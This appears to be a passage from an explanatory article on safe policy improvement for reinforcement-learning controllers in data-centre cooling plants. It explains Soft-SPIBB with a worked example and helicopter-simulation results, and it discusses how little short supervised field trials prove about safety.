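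In one of Ali and colleagues' replay experiments, an early learner's proposed valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's. Replay and shadow mode are good at revealing such extreme proposals before they reach a valve, but they can't show how a plausible, untested proposal would have affected the room.

Methods designed to be cautious about untried actions can also fail. Zhan and colleagues tested several on a small installation with 22 servers, because a violation would have been unacceptable in the commercial data centre. One was conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the logs. It still exceeded the test's stricter temperature limit of 22°C. Their own method stayed within the limit, but each method ran for only six hours at each of three server loads.

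### Letting the data limit the change

Zhan and colleagues' penalty for leaving the baseline's actions is equally strong whether the logs contain ten similar examples or ten thousand. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the permitted change depend on the amount of data. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, starts from a baseline $\pi_b$ that chooses among a finite list of actions with certain probabilities. In every state $s$, the new policy must satisfy

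$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $e(s,a)$ bounds the model's error for that action, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in the logs for that state. The user chooses $\epsilon$, which limits the total change.

Suppose the baseline takes action A 80 per cent of the time and action B 20 per cent, and the logs contain 400 examples of A and 100 of B. If $e$ is $1/\sqrt N$, the error is 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. Moving a probability $p$ from A to B then uses $0.15p$ of the budget. With $\epsilon=0.06$, $p$ can be at most 0.4, so the new policy may take B up to 60 per cent of the time. With a quarter of the data, both errors double and B can rise only to 40 per cent. With four times the data, the policy may switch to B completely.

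An earlier method, SPIBB, used a fixed threshold instead. It copied the baseline's probability for any action with too few examples and chose freely among the rest. Soft-SPIBB allows small changes even for rare actions. But if an action never appears in the logs for a state, its error bound is infinite and its probability can't change. Soft-SPIBB would therefore return a fully deterministic controller unchanged.

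Nadjahi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

below the baseline's, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The policy must also choose actions that the model rates, on average, at least as highly as the baseline's. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.06$, the permitted loss is six times $V_{\max}$. Two policies' returns can't differ by more than twice $V_{\max}$, so in this case the theorem rules out nothing. It also limits only the loss of return, not damage.

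They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, in a much simpler task than the hovering competition. Position and velocity are real numbers, but there are only nine actions, which combine forward, backward or no thrust in each of two directions. A flight ends when the helicopter reaches the edge of a box, for a reward that depends on its position, or when it flies too fast, for a reward of −1. The baseline was a neural network that chose its actions partly at random, so its logs contained some variety.

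Exact states almost never repeat in such a task, so the program estimated $N$ from the distance to logged states, much as PI-SRL uses distance to recognise known states. Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the training 300 times for each method and setting, with new logs each time, and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst tenth:

| Method, trained on 10,000 logged steps | Mean return | Mean return in the worst tenth of runs |
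|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.22 | −1 |
| SPIBB | above the baseline's | above the baseline's |
| Soft-SPIBB | higher than SPIBB's | higher than SPIBB's |

At the best value of $\epsilon$, even the worst tenth of Soft-SPIBB's runs had a higher average return than the baseline did over all its runs. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which has no such constraint, had an average return of −1 in its worst tenth of runs, the same as the penalty for flying too fast.

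The theorems don't cover the neural-network version, and an owner would have to try several policies on the machine to find the best $\epsilon$. Soft-SPIBB was less sensitive to this choice than SPIBB. Cooling plants are also difficult because many of their settings are real numbers. An engineer could divide each of 22 settings into three levels, but that would give more than 31 billion combinations.

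### How much the cooling trials prove about safety

A cooling plant is much easier to protect than a helicopter because it changes slowly. Suppose a mistake warms a room by 0.1°C per minute and the air is 3°C below its limit. The operators have half an hour, or six control decisions, to notice the problem and bring back the old controller. A clean record under these conditions therefore shows that the learner, its limits, the supervisors and the baseline were safe together, but not that the learner would have been safe alone. Luo and colleagues say that the plant sometimes removed their learner from control, but not how often.

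In the early stages of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the old controllers still ran most of the cooling units and could compensate for some of the learner's mistakes. The learner controlled every unit for only 79 hours of their main comparison. Even if all 2,000 hours were equivalent and independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at one temperature violation every 667 hours, or about 13 a year. The evidence is weaker than that, because neighbouring hours share the same weather, server loads and equipment.

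These trials were also too short to reveal some kinds of damage. Frequent switching can wear out a machine over years without breaking a temperature limit. Plants change too, as chillers become dirty and sensors drift. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions shifted. At one of Ali and colleagues' hotels, energy use relative to the peak heat and humidity outdoors was 26 per cent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. If a study compared the two years directly, a change of that size could hide any of the savings reported in these trials, or create a false one.

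Luo's and Zhan's teams ran their live tests in two chiller plants and two rooms in one data centre. Few other projects have reached live testing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11 per cent of studies tested their controllers in real buildings. It also describes a two-month trial in which a learned policy controlled indoor temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

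An owner can reasonably expect a supervised learner to save energy at a similar plant if the old controller can take over in time. The owner would need a record of every intervention, including those that prevented a violation, to estimate how often the old controller would have to take over.
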